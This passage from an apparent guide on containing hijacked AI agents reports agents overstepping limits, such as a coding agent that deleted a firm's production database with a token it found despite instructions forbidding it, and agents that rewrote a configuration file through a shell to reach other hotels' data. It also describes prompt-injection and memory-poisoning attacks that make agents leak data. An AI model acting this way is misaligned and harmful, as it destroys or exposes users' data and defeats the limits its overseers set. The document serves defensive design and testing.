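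|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 100% |
| 20 | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 40 | 95% | 94% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 56% | 44% |

Asking the owner to confirm all 100 actions lets through four times as many harmful ones as asking about 40. The extra 60 requests cover the remaining 5% of harmful actions, but they tire the owner so much that more get through overall.

The result depends on how well the rules select harmful actions. If the 20 requests in the second row included only half of the harmful actions, asking about everything would be slightly safer. In Turan's own simulation, a language model selected actions from a difficult set of 125. With the same reviewer, the best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people.

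Kodathala and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their own assumptions about fatigue. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when no actions required confirmation and 35% when every action did. Requiring confirmation only for amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of those successes were actions that hadn't required confirmation. The ranking of the policies changed when the researchers varied the assumptions.

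An experiment with people gives the argument less support. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant should be allowed to take each kind, ask first or be forbidden from taking it.

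| Who decided | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People who decided every time still approved 40% of the unrequested actions. Some of those approvals were reasonable. For instance, most people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might well have wanted. Excluding that call, they approved 32%.

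The group with its own rules did worst, mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Receiving fewer requests didn't make them more careful. But 18 requests in under two and a half minutes may be too few to cause fatigue, and Turan's model assumes that it doesn't begin before the 25th request. So the experiment doesn't refute the fatigue argument, but it shows that people who get fewer requests don't necessarily pay closer attention to them.

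The firm should use fixed rules to settle as many of its assistant's actions as possible without asking the owner. It can forbid actions the assistant never needs, such as permanently deleting mail, and allow those that do little harm. The owner then has to decide only about cases such as a new supplier or an unusually large order.

### Watching the agent and checking its work

Some products let the user watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with websites that contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices such as sharing data or buying extras. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip it to reject what the agent was doing.

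People avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, four equally often, and two less often. The share who avoided harmful settings that a site had preselected rose from 33% to 80%. Much of the improvement came from people stopping a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't recognised the manipulation.

Supervising the agent also narrowed participants' attention. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." But when the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, people almost always examined the action first. This suggests that asking for confirmation at the right moment works better than having people watch continuously. However, the study was small and tested manipulative websites rather than hijacked agents.

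Reviewing finished work is harder still when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but had a hidden defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result.

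In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when people fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. People who often used agents in their own work did no better than those who didn't.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and reviewing code differs from approving a payment, so these rates don't carry over to confirmation steps. But the participants' overconfidence is a reason not to judge a firm's approvers by how sure they feel.

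### Language models as approvers

A language model doesn't get bored, and some products already use one to approve actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine companies in this role, using 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. They gave the models each request as the agent described it and as trusted software displayed it.

The models caught 30% of the harmful requests with only the agent's description and 98% with the trusted display. The actions were the same in both cases, but the agent's description often left out the harmful part. Every model improved with the trusted display, and even the weakest caught 90%.

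The trusted display also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholder text in place of real message content, and many models objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate was about 2%. A deployer should still expect some extra refusals, because a fuller display gives the approver more to question.

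All the approvers in the test were language models that read every line of the display, which a busy person may not do, so the test is not evidence about people. The models did equally well with and without the agent's explanation on the screen, unlike the simulated approver who trusted it.

The test also doesn't show how the models would cope with an attacker who had studied them. Wang and colleagues warn that using one model to guard another creates a circular dependency, because planted text that fools the agent may also fool the model approving its actions. A trusted display reduces this risk by showing the approver the details of an action instead of the web page that prompted it. But some of those details, such as the text of an email, may still come from the attacker.

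A model that approves actions is therefore closer to a detector than to a limit. It suits frequent actions with small consequences, where a person would soon stop reading the requests. In the small firm, a model could check routine replies to customers, while the owner approves payments to new accounts and any change to the assistant's limits.

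## Making actions slow, reversible and easy to stop

People approve some harmful requests even when the screen shows them everything they need to know. A firm can therefore make the agent's actions provisional, so that someone can still cancel or reverse them afterwards. This also helps with actions too frequent to confirm one by one, and with the agent's own mistakes.

### From final to provisional

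| Final action | Provisional version | What makes it final |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Saving a draft | A person sends it |
| Changing live code | Changing a separate copy, called a branch | A person merges the branch |
| Transferring money | Scheduling the transfer for the next working day | The holding period ends |
| Deleting a folder | Moving it to the trash | The holding period ends |
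| Overwriting a file | Saving a new version beside the old one | The storage service removes the old version after a set time |

Drafts and branches take effect only when a person acts, so they are safe even if nobody is paying attention. A holding period lets the action go through unless someone steps in, so it helps only if somebody notices in time. The small firm should use drafts for invoices, because it can't recall a false invoice that a customer has already paid.

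Drafts, trash folders and holding periods limit the damage only if the agent can't take the final step itself. If an email assistant can send mail as well as save drafts, a hijacked assistant will send the mail. Its credential must not allow it to send mail, empty the trash or shorten the holding period.

### One deletion, with and without a delay

Suppose an attacker hijacks the firm's assistant at seven on Friday evening and makes it delete the folder of customer contracts.

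| Step | Immediate deletion | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks the storage service to delete the folder | The service checks the credential and agrees | The service checks the credential and agrees |
| The service acts | It erases the files and their earlier versions | It hides the folder, schedules the erasure for 30 days later, and alerts the owner at an address the assistant can't read |
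| The assistant tries to make the loss permanent | Nothing is left to erase | The service refuses to empty the trash or bring the date forward |
| The owner looks on Monday at nine | The contracts are gone | The owner restores the folder |

The cloud company Railway has offered both permanent and reversible deletion. In April 2026, a customer asked whether Railway could recover a deleted volume, which is a virtual disk. An employee replied that deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the website (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway later extended the window to the API (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). When another customer accidentally deleted a volume in May, Railway's support bot pointed to an emailed link that could restore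 it within 48 hours (shawn-gay, *Postgres DB Recovery*, 2026).

Even 48 hours would be too short for the small firm. A deletion at 7 p.m. on Friday would become final at 7 p.m. on Sunday, 14 hours before anyone looked. The holding period has to be longer than the longest time the agent runs unwatched, including holidays. A hijacked agent could also delete the message containing the restoration link if it can use the mailbox where the message arrives.

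A delay also protects only against the kind of deletion it covers. Another Railway customer lost data when a command erased it inside a running database but left the volume in place. The customer asked Railway to rescue the data, as it had after a volume deletion, but a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two very different scenarios.

### Backups under a separate login

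A hijacked agent can destroy both the data and the backups if its credentials give access to both. The safest setup is for the backup system to log in to the agent's storage and copy the data, so that no credential on the agent's side gives access to the backups. If the agent's computer has to send the copies itself, its credential should let it add new backups but not change or delete old ones.

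A snapshot records the state of files at one moment and is usually kept on the same storage as the files. It is quick to restore but is lost if someone deletes that storage. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git has a similar weakness, because it keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that the agent can erase.

The firm also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice a problem. If it keeps seven daily copies and nobody notices that an agent has corrupted a file, every copy contains the corrupted version after a week. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file misuse. Where the reports showed whether and when users noticed the harm, they usually noticed at once, but in 10% of cases they noticed only later, and in 8% they never did. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent, and another 29% took substantial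 effort to repair.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the loss of its production database, the one its customers were using, to 24 April 2026. This appears to be the nine-second deletion that Jarmak recounts. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this order of events:

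1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the service, and ran into a problem with a credential.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which it assumed belonged only to staging.
3. It found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it opened the whole account.
4. It sent one deletion request, and Railway carried it out immediately. The volume held the production data, and its backups disappeared too.

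Neither Crane nor Railway describes any planted instructions, so this was a mistake, not an attack. The agent ran a destructive command even though its instructions prohibited this unless the user asked. A hijacked agent could have sent the same request.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. Its customers had no booking records for the people arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, but it had done so by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

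A token restricted to staging would have prevented the loss. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab says it did but admits that the set-up process made it easy to create a broad one. The 48-hour delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse, but at the time it applied only to deletions made through the website, and agents use the API. A recent backup with another company would have limited the loss to changes made since then. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps its own off-site copies for disasters, but a customer shouldn't rely on copies it can't restore itself.

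### Undo for a whole task

Most services offer undo for one action at a time, but researchers have built systems that hold back everything an agent does during a task. In YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, the agent works as usual, but its changes are stored separately, and only the user can apply them to the real files. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command added, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

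The test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a code formatter, had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the real files were still intact and the user could reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code had a similar success rate with YoloFS (99%) and without it (98%), but needed the user less than half as often with it.

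The eight corrections are encouraging for accidents, but a hijacked agent would probably leave the attacker's changes in place. The protection against attacks comes from letting only the user apply changes. The user still has to spot the harmful ones, but reviewing one list at the end should be less tiring than answering dozens of requests.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to messages and other outside actions. The system makes file changes on a copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise it and post the summary in a work chat. Each step looks routine, but Cordon records that the message came from the log. In the researchers' tests, it stopped all 45 harmful workflows before anything became final, while strategies modelled on existing defences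 stopped 14. The researchers adapted those defences themselves, so the originals might have done better. Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it.

Other systems try to undo completed actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a charge, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. But a language model writes the recovery steps, so they may be wrong.

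### What undo can't reach

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The small firm can restore 40,000 deleted messages from a backup, but it can't fully reverse the leak of even one, because leaked data always fails the last condition.

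They rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 in the class whose actions are hardest to undo, which is more than half of the 203 tools that do anything beyond reading. The ratings are drafts, and the true share may be higher. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with suggestions from an AI, kept 75 and moved 67 to a class whose actions are harder to undo.

Restoring old data can also cause harm. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, going back to the snapshot erases the colleague's work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, merging the versions preserved later edits to a different paragraph, but a person had to settle overlapping edits. After an attack, the firm should save the current files before restoring the old ones.

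Payments are often only partly reversible. *NaSh* (2025) notes that a cloud service might let a user undo an action but not the charge for it, or allow undo only for a limited time. A payment that can't be reversed, like a leak, has to be prevented or kept small before it happens.

### Limits on records, messages and files

A rate limit caps how often an agent can do something. It works like a daily spending cap, but covers harms that have no price. O'Reilly recommends enforcing it with ordinary code outside the model.

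Suppose the small firm's customer database holds 50,000 records, an attacker hijacks the assistant, and someone stops it after eight hours.

most records exposed = records allowed per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

With a limit of 30 records an hour, the attacker gets at most 240 records in eight hours. Without a limit, an agent that reads two records a second would copy all 50,000 in just under seven hours.

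As with the spending cap, the firm can start from normal use and leave some room above it. These figures are illustrative.

| Action | Busiest normal hour | Limit per hour | Most in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records read | 20 | 30 | 240 |
| Routine replies sent | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| Shared files changed or deleted | 15 | 25 | 200 |

The limit has to count records, not requests, because one database query can return all 50,000 records. It also has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't bypass, such as the database or a credential broker. If the agent has a shell, the file system should enforce any limit on file changes.

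*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to a mistake with junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another. Coding agents often have good reason to change hundreds of files at once, so a limit of 25 changes an hour would stop them from working. But a limit that suspended the agent after 500 deletions in a minute would have saved more than 47,000 files.

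Suspending the agent and alerting someone is better than just slowing it down, because the attack is also detected sooner. A patient attacker can avoid the alert by staying under the limit. At 29 records an hour, copying the whole database would take about 72 days. An additional cap of 1,000 records a month would extend that to more than four years, though an attacker who can search the database will take the most valuable records first.

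### Stopping a hijacked agent

When someone suspects a hijacking, the order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the agent. This usually takes one action and prevents new damage while the firm works through the rest.
2. Cancel its credentials, including logged-in browser sessions, keys held by a broker, and any new credentials the agent has created.
3. Freeze its card and any wallet it can use.
4. Check what is already in progress, such as scheduled emails, transfers in a holding period, card payments awaiting capture, and work passed to other agents.

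If money is leaving quickly, one person should stop the agent while another freezes the card. Both need instructions prepared in advance and accounts that the agent can't reach. Suspending the agent is better than deleting it, because the firm will need its logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats suspension and retirement as separate states for this reason. It suggests revoking access after a detected injection, a leaked credential, corrupted memory or an unusual pattern of actions.

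An agent's built-in stop button may not stop every action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that actions could still go through after a pause, cancellation or timeout. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass. The gate blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. The system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) also checks a stop switch before every action, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action.

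Stopping an agent may not stop actions it has already passed to other programs, so those need a separate check. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that makes a reservation and puts a message in a queue. The operator then stops the agent, cancels its token and sees the program exit, but another program picks up the message and completes the reservation. In the paper's small simulation, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the agent's authority at its source prevented such a late action, but adding a block at the service that would carry it out did. Zhu and Wang also advise firms to assume that something is still pending unless the service confirms that nothing is.

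Cancelling a token can also take time to work. Some services check tokens without contacting the issuer, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that contacting the issuer every time would solve this but would delay every request. If a hijacked agent reads 30 records an hour, it could read another five after cancellation with a ten-minute token, but 720 with a one-day token. The issuer also has to refuse to renew the cancelled token.

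*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, as well as how long it lasts. If a token allows only 50 single-record reads, an attacker can use it to get at most 50 records, however long it takes to cancel the token.

### Instructions that survive a restart

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences or facts about a project. If planted text gets into those notes, restarting the agent doesn't remove it. According to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), software often loads the notes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that models give the most weight, so defences that inspect web pages and emails miss the planted text. In tests for *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a planted rule survived two harmless sessions, and agents that could still search their memory retrieved it in all 2,160 runs.

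How easily planted text gets into memory depends on the agent and the model. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) gave agents an ordinary question to answer and documents that contained a hidden rule. Across two agent programs and three DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent saved the rule to memory in 62% to 78% of trials. The saved rule made the agent leak private information in 31% to 93% of trials when the user asked for something routine in a later session, such as a new calendar event. A defence in the prompt often kept the rule out of memory but did little once the rule was saved.

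Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found it hard to make Claude Code and Codex, running Anthropic and OpenAI models, overwrite their own memory files this way. So they put the instructions in the files directly. One instruction told the agent to add code that would expose a private key. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time but never removed the instruction from the file. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in eight of ten trials. Because the instruction stays in the file, a refusal in one session doesn't protect the next, which might run on a weaker model.

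In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), telling the model not to save instructions from outside content worked almost perfectly with some models but not with others. Making the memory read-only whenever the agent reads text from strangers is more reliable, but the agent then can't learn anything from those sessions.

After an attack, the firm should restore the agent's memory to a version from before the planted text arrived. *ChronoMem* (2026) makes this possible by saving a complete copy each time the agent writes to its memory. If nobody knows when the text arrived, clearing the memory and re-entering the important preferences by hand is safer. *AgentRewind* (2026), a tool for undoing an agent's work, restores the agent's conversation and files together. This can remove planted text from both, but the tool also carries notes from the abandoned attempt into the new one, and those notes could contain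 planted text.

Before restarting the assistant, the firm should remove the original email from the inbox, or the assistant may read it and follow the same instructions again. The firm should also check every other place the assistant reads from, including shared folders and project instructions.

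## Testing the limits as if the agent were hostile

An agent that is working normally rarely reaches its limits, so a limit can be missing, switched off or set on the wrong account for months before anyone notices. The small firm can test its limits safely on a copy of its system with invented emails and pretend money. In the copy, it replaces the model with a script that attempts every action the assistant's permissions allow. It then measures the damage the script did in dollars, messages, files and accounts.

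### Replacing the model with a script

The script gets the same tools, sandbox and network access as the assistant, and credentials with the same scopes. It has no prompt to follow and no training that might make it refuse, so an instruction never to spend more than $60 has no effect on it. Any limit that depends on the model's good behaviour fails at once.

A test with a real model can fail to show whether the limits work, because the model may refuse the harmful requests itself. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) first attacked three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. They refused every harmful request with or without protection, so the 0% attack success rate did not measure the protection. Fokou then bypassed the models and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the system. All 280 ran without protection, and three ran with it.

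Those three are not a reliable worst case. Early runs had exposed gaps, such as credential files that no rule covered, and Fokou closed those gaps before reporting the result. Fixed policy rules also accounted for only 43 of the blocks. Most of the others came from classifiers, pattern-matching and a second language model, which an attacker might get past with different wording.

An attack success rate combines whether the model chooses a harmful action with whether the service carries it out. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured the two separately. Five small open-weight models worked through 128 scenarios containing planted instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded each action a model chose, then submitted the identical request with a broad credential and with narrow ones. Of the 2,054 actions the models chose outside their tasks, 1,649 ran with the broad credential and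 none ran with the narrow ones. The other 405 failed even with the broad credential, so a test with only the narrow credentials would have wrongly counted them as stopped by the limits.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, assume that the attacker fully controls the agent and require the limit to hold anyway. They point out that passing any number of trials with a real model only bounds how often the model fails and can't show that it never will. For a deployer, the attack success rate estimates how often an attack works, and a test that treats the agent as hostile measures the loss when one does.

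Some protections that look external still depend on the model's output. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that enforcement cut the attack success rate to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku. For Grok-4, the rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because the model's review of its own plan rarely produced a safety flag that the software could read. Testing with a script that never produces the flag in place of the model would have exposed this dependence on the first run.

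### Five tests, in order

The table applies the tests to the firm's assistant, with a cap of $60 a purchase and $200 a month.

| Test | What the script does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted and forbidden calls | Reads an order email, then a password-reset email. Spends $60, then $61 | The first call in each pair works and the second fails |
| 2. Totals | Makes $10 purchases until something stops it | Spending stops at $200 |
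| 3. Several agents at once | Runs ten copies that each try to spend $60 in the same second | All ten together spend no more than $200 |
| 4. Expired and revoked credentials | Keeps using a token after it expires, and another after the firm cancels it | The service refuses every request |
| 5. Checking service down | Repeats the permitted calls with the checker switched off | The system refuses them |

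The script tries permitted calls first because a broken test can make the limits look perfect. If the script has the wrong password, for example, every call fails and the limits seem to have blocked everything. For the same reason, the firm should run the script once with the limits off to confirm that it does the full damage. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier check in their code had recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned. They now take results from the server's log, not from the agent's account of what it did.

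Tests of forbidden calls should include strange values as well as large ones. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that lets one agent give part of its budget to another. One version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance. That version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The next version fixed both faults.

The script should also try other kinds of purchase. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a limit set for one category of seller doesn't block the others. A card with a $200 cap on office supplies would still work at electronics shops unless the firm also restricted the permitted categories.

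A server can check an agent's permissions correctly and still allow harm. Baig and colleagues gave agents a task at one hotel and a credential that covered three. The tool let the agent name a hotel, and the server checked that the credential covered it. When a user gave a plausible business reason, agents requested another hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time. The researchers then removed the hotel's name from the tool's inputs, so agents could not specify a different one.

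After the tool was closed, data still leaked in 12 of 56 trials. Some agents also had a shell, and they rewrote the file that recorded which hotel they were working for. The researchers hadn't at first treated the shell as part of the experiment. A script tests only what its author thought of, so after running it, the firm should have a capable agent try to get past the limits on the copy.

The firm should test **caps on total spending** across a reset, such as midnight or the end of a month. It should also try replacing the card. Stripe counts spending on the old card towards the new one's limit, but other issuers may start again from zero.

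**Several agents running at once** can overspend a budget that works for one. Suppose $60 is left this month. Three copies of the assistant each check the balance, see $60 and place a $60 order, for a total of $180. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault with agents sharing a budget for model use. The agents overspent in all 30 trials with an unprotected counter, but never when only one agent could change the counter at a time. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning budgets, from 21 software projects. These reports come from public complaints, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

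The remedy is to reserve the money before acting. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes checking whether an action fits the budget from reserving its maximum cost and correcting the amount afterwards. With a reservation, the first copy reserves the last $60 and the software refuses the other two. The delay in Stripe's running totals, described earlier, can cause the same problem on a card.

**Revoked credentials** may keep working for several minutes. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (May 2026) reports ten trials in which the security firm Aikido created a Google key, deleted it and kept sending three to five requests a second. The deleted keys worked for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. At two emails a second, an attacker could copy 2,760 messages in 23 minutes. Google first declined to treat this as a security problem, then reopened the report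 as a top-priority bug. Two other kinds of Google credential stopped working sooner, one in about five seconds and the other in about a minute.

A deleted key may still work even after one request has been refused. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, because the deletion reached some of Google's servers before others. The script should therefore keep sending requests until every one has failed for several minutes. The firm can then include the longest delay in its instructions for stopping a hijacked agent.

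**When the checking service is down**, the system should refuse the action, although this may not be the default. A firm might check for repeat charges and inflated prices on its own server, and have Stripe consult that server about each payment. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, the server has two seconds to answer. After that, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to a setting chosen in advance. If the firm never connects a server, Stripe approves the payment without this check. Stripe applies the caps set in its own system before consulting the server, so they don't depend on it.

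Refusing payments during an outage can block legitimate purchases. Pulsetic's *Elevated Issuing API Errors* (2026) records 55 minutes on 17 July when Stripe's customers received no authorisation requests and had transactions declined. If Stripe declines a payment but can't reach the card network, the network may still approve it, and the shop may collect the money.

The system should also deny access when information is missing. Baig and colleagues gave their system an empty list of permitted hotels and checked that it returned no records. In careless code, an empty list can remove the filter, so the agent sees every record. They ran some of these checks on a local copy with stronger enforcement than the live system, and they don't claim those results for the live one. For the firm's test results to apply to its live assistant, the copy it tests needs the same settings.

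### The small firm before and after

Suppose the firm now applies four limits:

- The card allows $60 a purchase and $200 a month.
- The assistant can read only the 300 emails labelled as orders, and can't delete or relabel them.
- It can save drafts but not send them.
- The storage service takes snapshots of the shared files, under a login that the assistant doesn't have.

The first column of losses shows the worst case from the firm's original inventory. The second shows the losses the script could still cause over a weekend when nobody is watching. All figures in this example, including the costs given later, are illustrative.

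| Kind of harm | Before | After | Limit that does most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $10,000 | $200, or $400 if the month ends that weekend | Monthly cap |
| False invoices sent | No fixed ceiling | None, unless a person sends a false draft | Drafts only |
| Mail disclosed | 40,000 messages | 300 order emails | Narrow read access |
| Shared files disclosed | Every file | Every file | None |
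| Mail destroyed | 40,000 messages | None | Narrow read access |
| Shared files destroyed | Every file | Changes since the last snapshot | Snapshots |
| Other accounts taken over | 30 | None, if no reset message carries the "Orders" label | Narrow read access |

The fourth row didn't improve, because snapshots can restore a file but can't keep it secret. The assistant no longer sends email, but it can still write to the online shop. If the shop hosts outside sellers, the script could leak a customer's contract to any of them by pasting it into the delivery note of a $5 order. The firm should limit the assistant to the one folder it uses for orders, then run the script again.

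The last row depends on how the mail system applies labels. If it labels everything from the online shop as an order, the shop's password-reset messages will be among the 300. The firm can test this by requesting a reset for a dummy version of each of the 30 accounts and checking which of the reset messages the script can read.

Switching off one limit at a time shows how much damage each one prevents, and narrow read access prevents the most. Without the monthly cap, the script can again spend the full $10,000 over the weekend, despite the $60 limit. Without narrow read access, it can again read all 40,000 messages and take over the 30 accounts, and the card and draft limits don't prevent this.

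A hijacked assistant could still do some harm without breaking the rules. It could waste $200 on the wrong supplies, or learn the names and addresses in 300 orders. It could also put a false account number in a draft invoice, and the person checking the draft might miss the error and send it. The script counts only the first two harms, since it can't measure how carefully the firm's staff read.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that the firm's rules are the right ones. In an experiment for *KedgeFlow* (2026), researchers deliberately made the rules too loose, and a scripted agent asked to take a protected server out of service. The system enforced the rules correctly and allowed the action. The firm therefore has to judge the result by the harm done, not by whether every refusal matched a rule.

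### What the limits cost

To measure how much the limits hinder ordinary work, the firm can run a month of ordinary tasks through the same copy, this time with the real model. It counts the tasks the limits block and the confirmations they add, and measures the time people spend on both.

The firm's assistant normally makes about 13 small purchases a month, averaging $41. A $200 cap allows four of them and refuses nine. The table assumes that an employee needs five minutes to make a purchase the cap refused, two minutes to answer a question the assistant can't, and 30 seconds to check and send a draft.

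| Limit | Tasks refused each month | Confirmations added | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 a purchase and $200 a month | 9 purchases | 0 | 45 |
| Only the 300 order emails | 20 questions about other mail | 0 | 40 |
| Drafts only | 0 | 160 | 80 |
| Snapshots | 0 | 0 | 10, to test a restore |
| Total | 29 | 160 | 175 |

The firm spends just under three hours a month on these limits. Narrow read access is well worth its 40 minutes because it protects 39,700 messages and 30 accounts. Checking drafts takes the longest, but it guards against false invoices, where the possible loss had no upper limit.

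The $200 monthly cap takes more time to manage than its protection justifies. The firm could replace it with the $300 prepaid balance considered earlier, which would let all the ordinary purchases through and need about two top-ups a month. At five minutes per top-up, the switch would save 35 minutes a month, or seven hours a year. The worst-case loss would rise by $100 on most weekends, but would fall from $400 to $300 on a weekend when the month ends.

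With 200 planted emails a year and a 0.1% chance that each succeeds, the extra $100 adds about $20 to the expected annual loss. If attacks succeeded 20 times as often, it would add $400, and the seven hours of work begin to look worthwhile at roughly that level. Whoever tops up the balance should first check what the assistant bought, or a patient attacker will spend the next $300 too.

Published tests give some idea of how much the loss of legitimate work can vary. Fokou's strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The default settings let three attacks through and blocked none of the legitimate actions. In tests by Ma and colleagues, one filter cut the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Both losses came largely from software that tries to detect malicious text or actions.

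Fixed permissions can block and delay much less legitimate work. Hagverdiyev's narrow credentials blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made under attack, and even the slowest check had a median response time under 25 milliseconds. But Hagverdiyev had written each permission to fit its task. A firm has to guess what its agent will need, and a wrong guess doesn't always produce a visible refusal. Jarmak cites a company whose overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information. A firm should therefore check the quality of its agent's answers as well as the number of refusals.

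### What benchmarks can and cannot show

Deployers can use a benchmark to compare defences on the same tasks, measure how much ordinary work an agent still completes, and find weak defences. They can't use it to determine their own worst-case loss, because the benchmark's tools, data and permissions are invented.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a tool filter with GPT-4o on their *AgentDojo* benchmark. Before reading any outside data, the model kept only the tools it needed for the user's task. To summarise some emails, for example, it might keep only the tool for reading mail. If one of the emails contained a planted instruction to forward them, the agent would then have no tool for sending. Attacks succeeded in roughly half of cases against the unprotected agent, and still succeeded in 7.5% with the filter.

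The filter couldn't help in the 17% of test cases where the user's task required the tools the attacker wanted. For example, an agent that pays a bill needs a payment tool, which an attacker could use to steal money. The filter also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance. And if one session covers several tasks, an attacker can plant text that instructs the agent to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

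The 17% figure is a better measure of the limit than the measured attack success rate of 7.5%. A hostile script would use whatever tools were left, so it could have reached the attacker's goal in at least 17% of cases. The measured rate was lower because GPT-4o sometimes ignored the planted text or failed to carry out its instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack at the time, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task. A low success rate could therefore reflect the model's incompetence as well as good protection.

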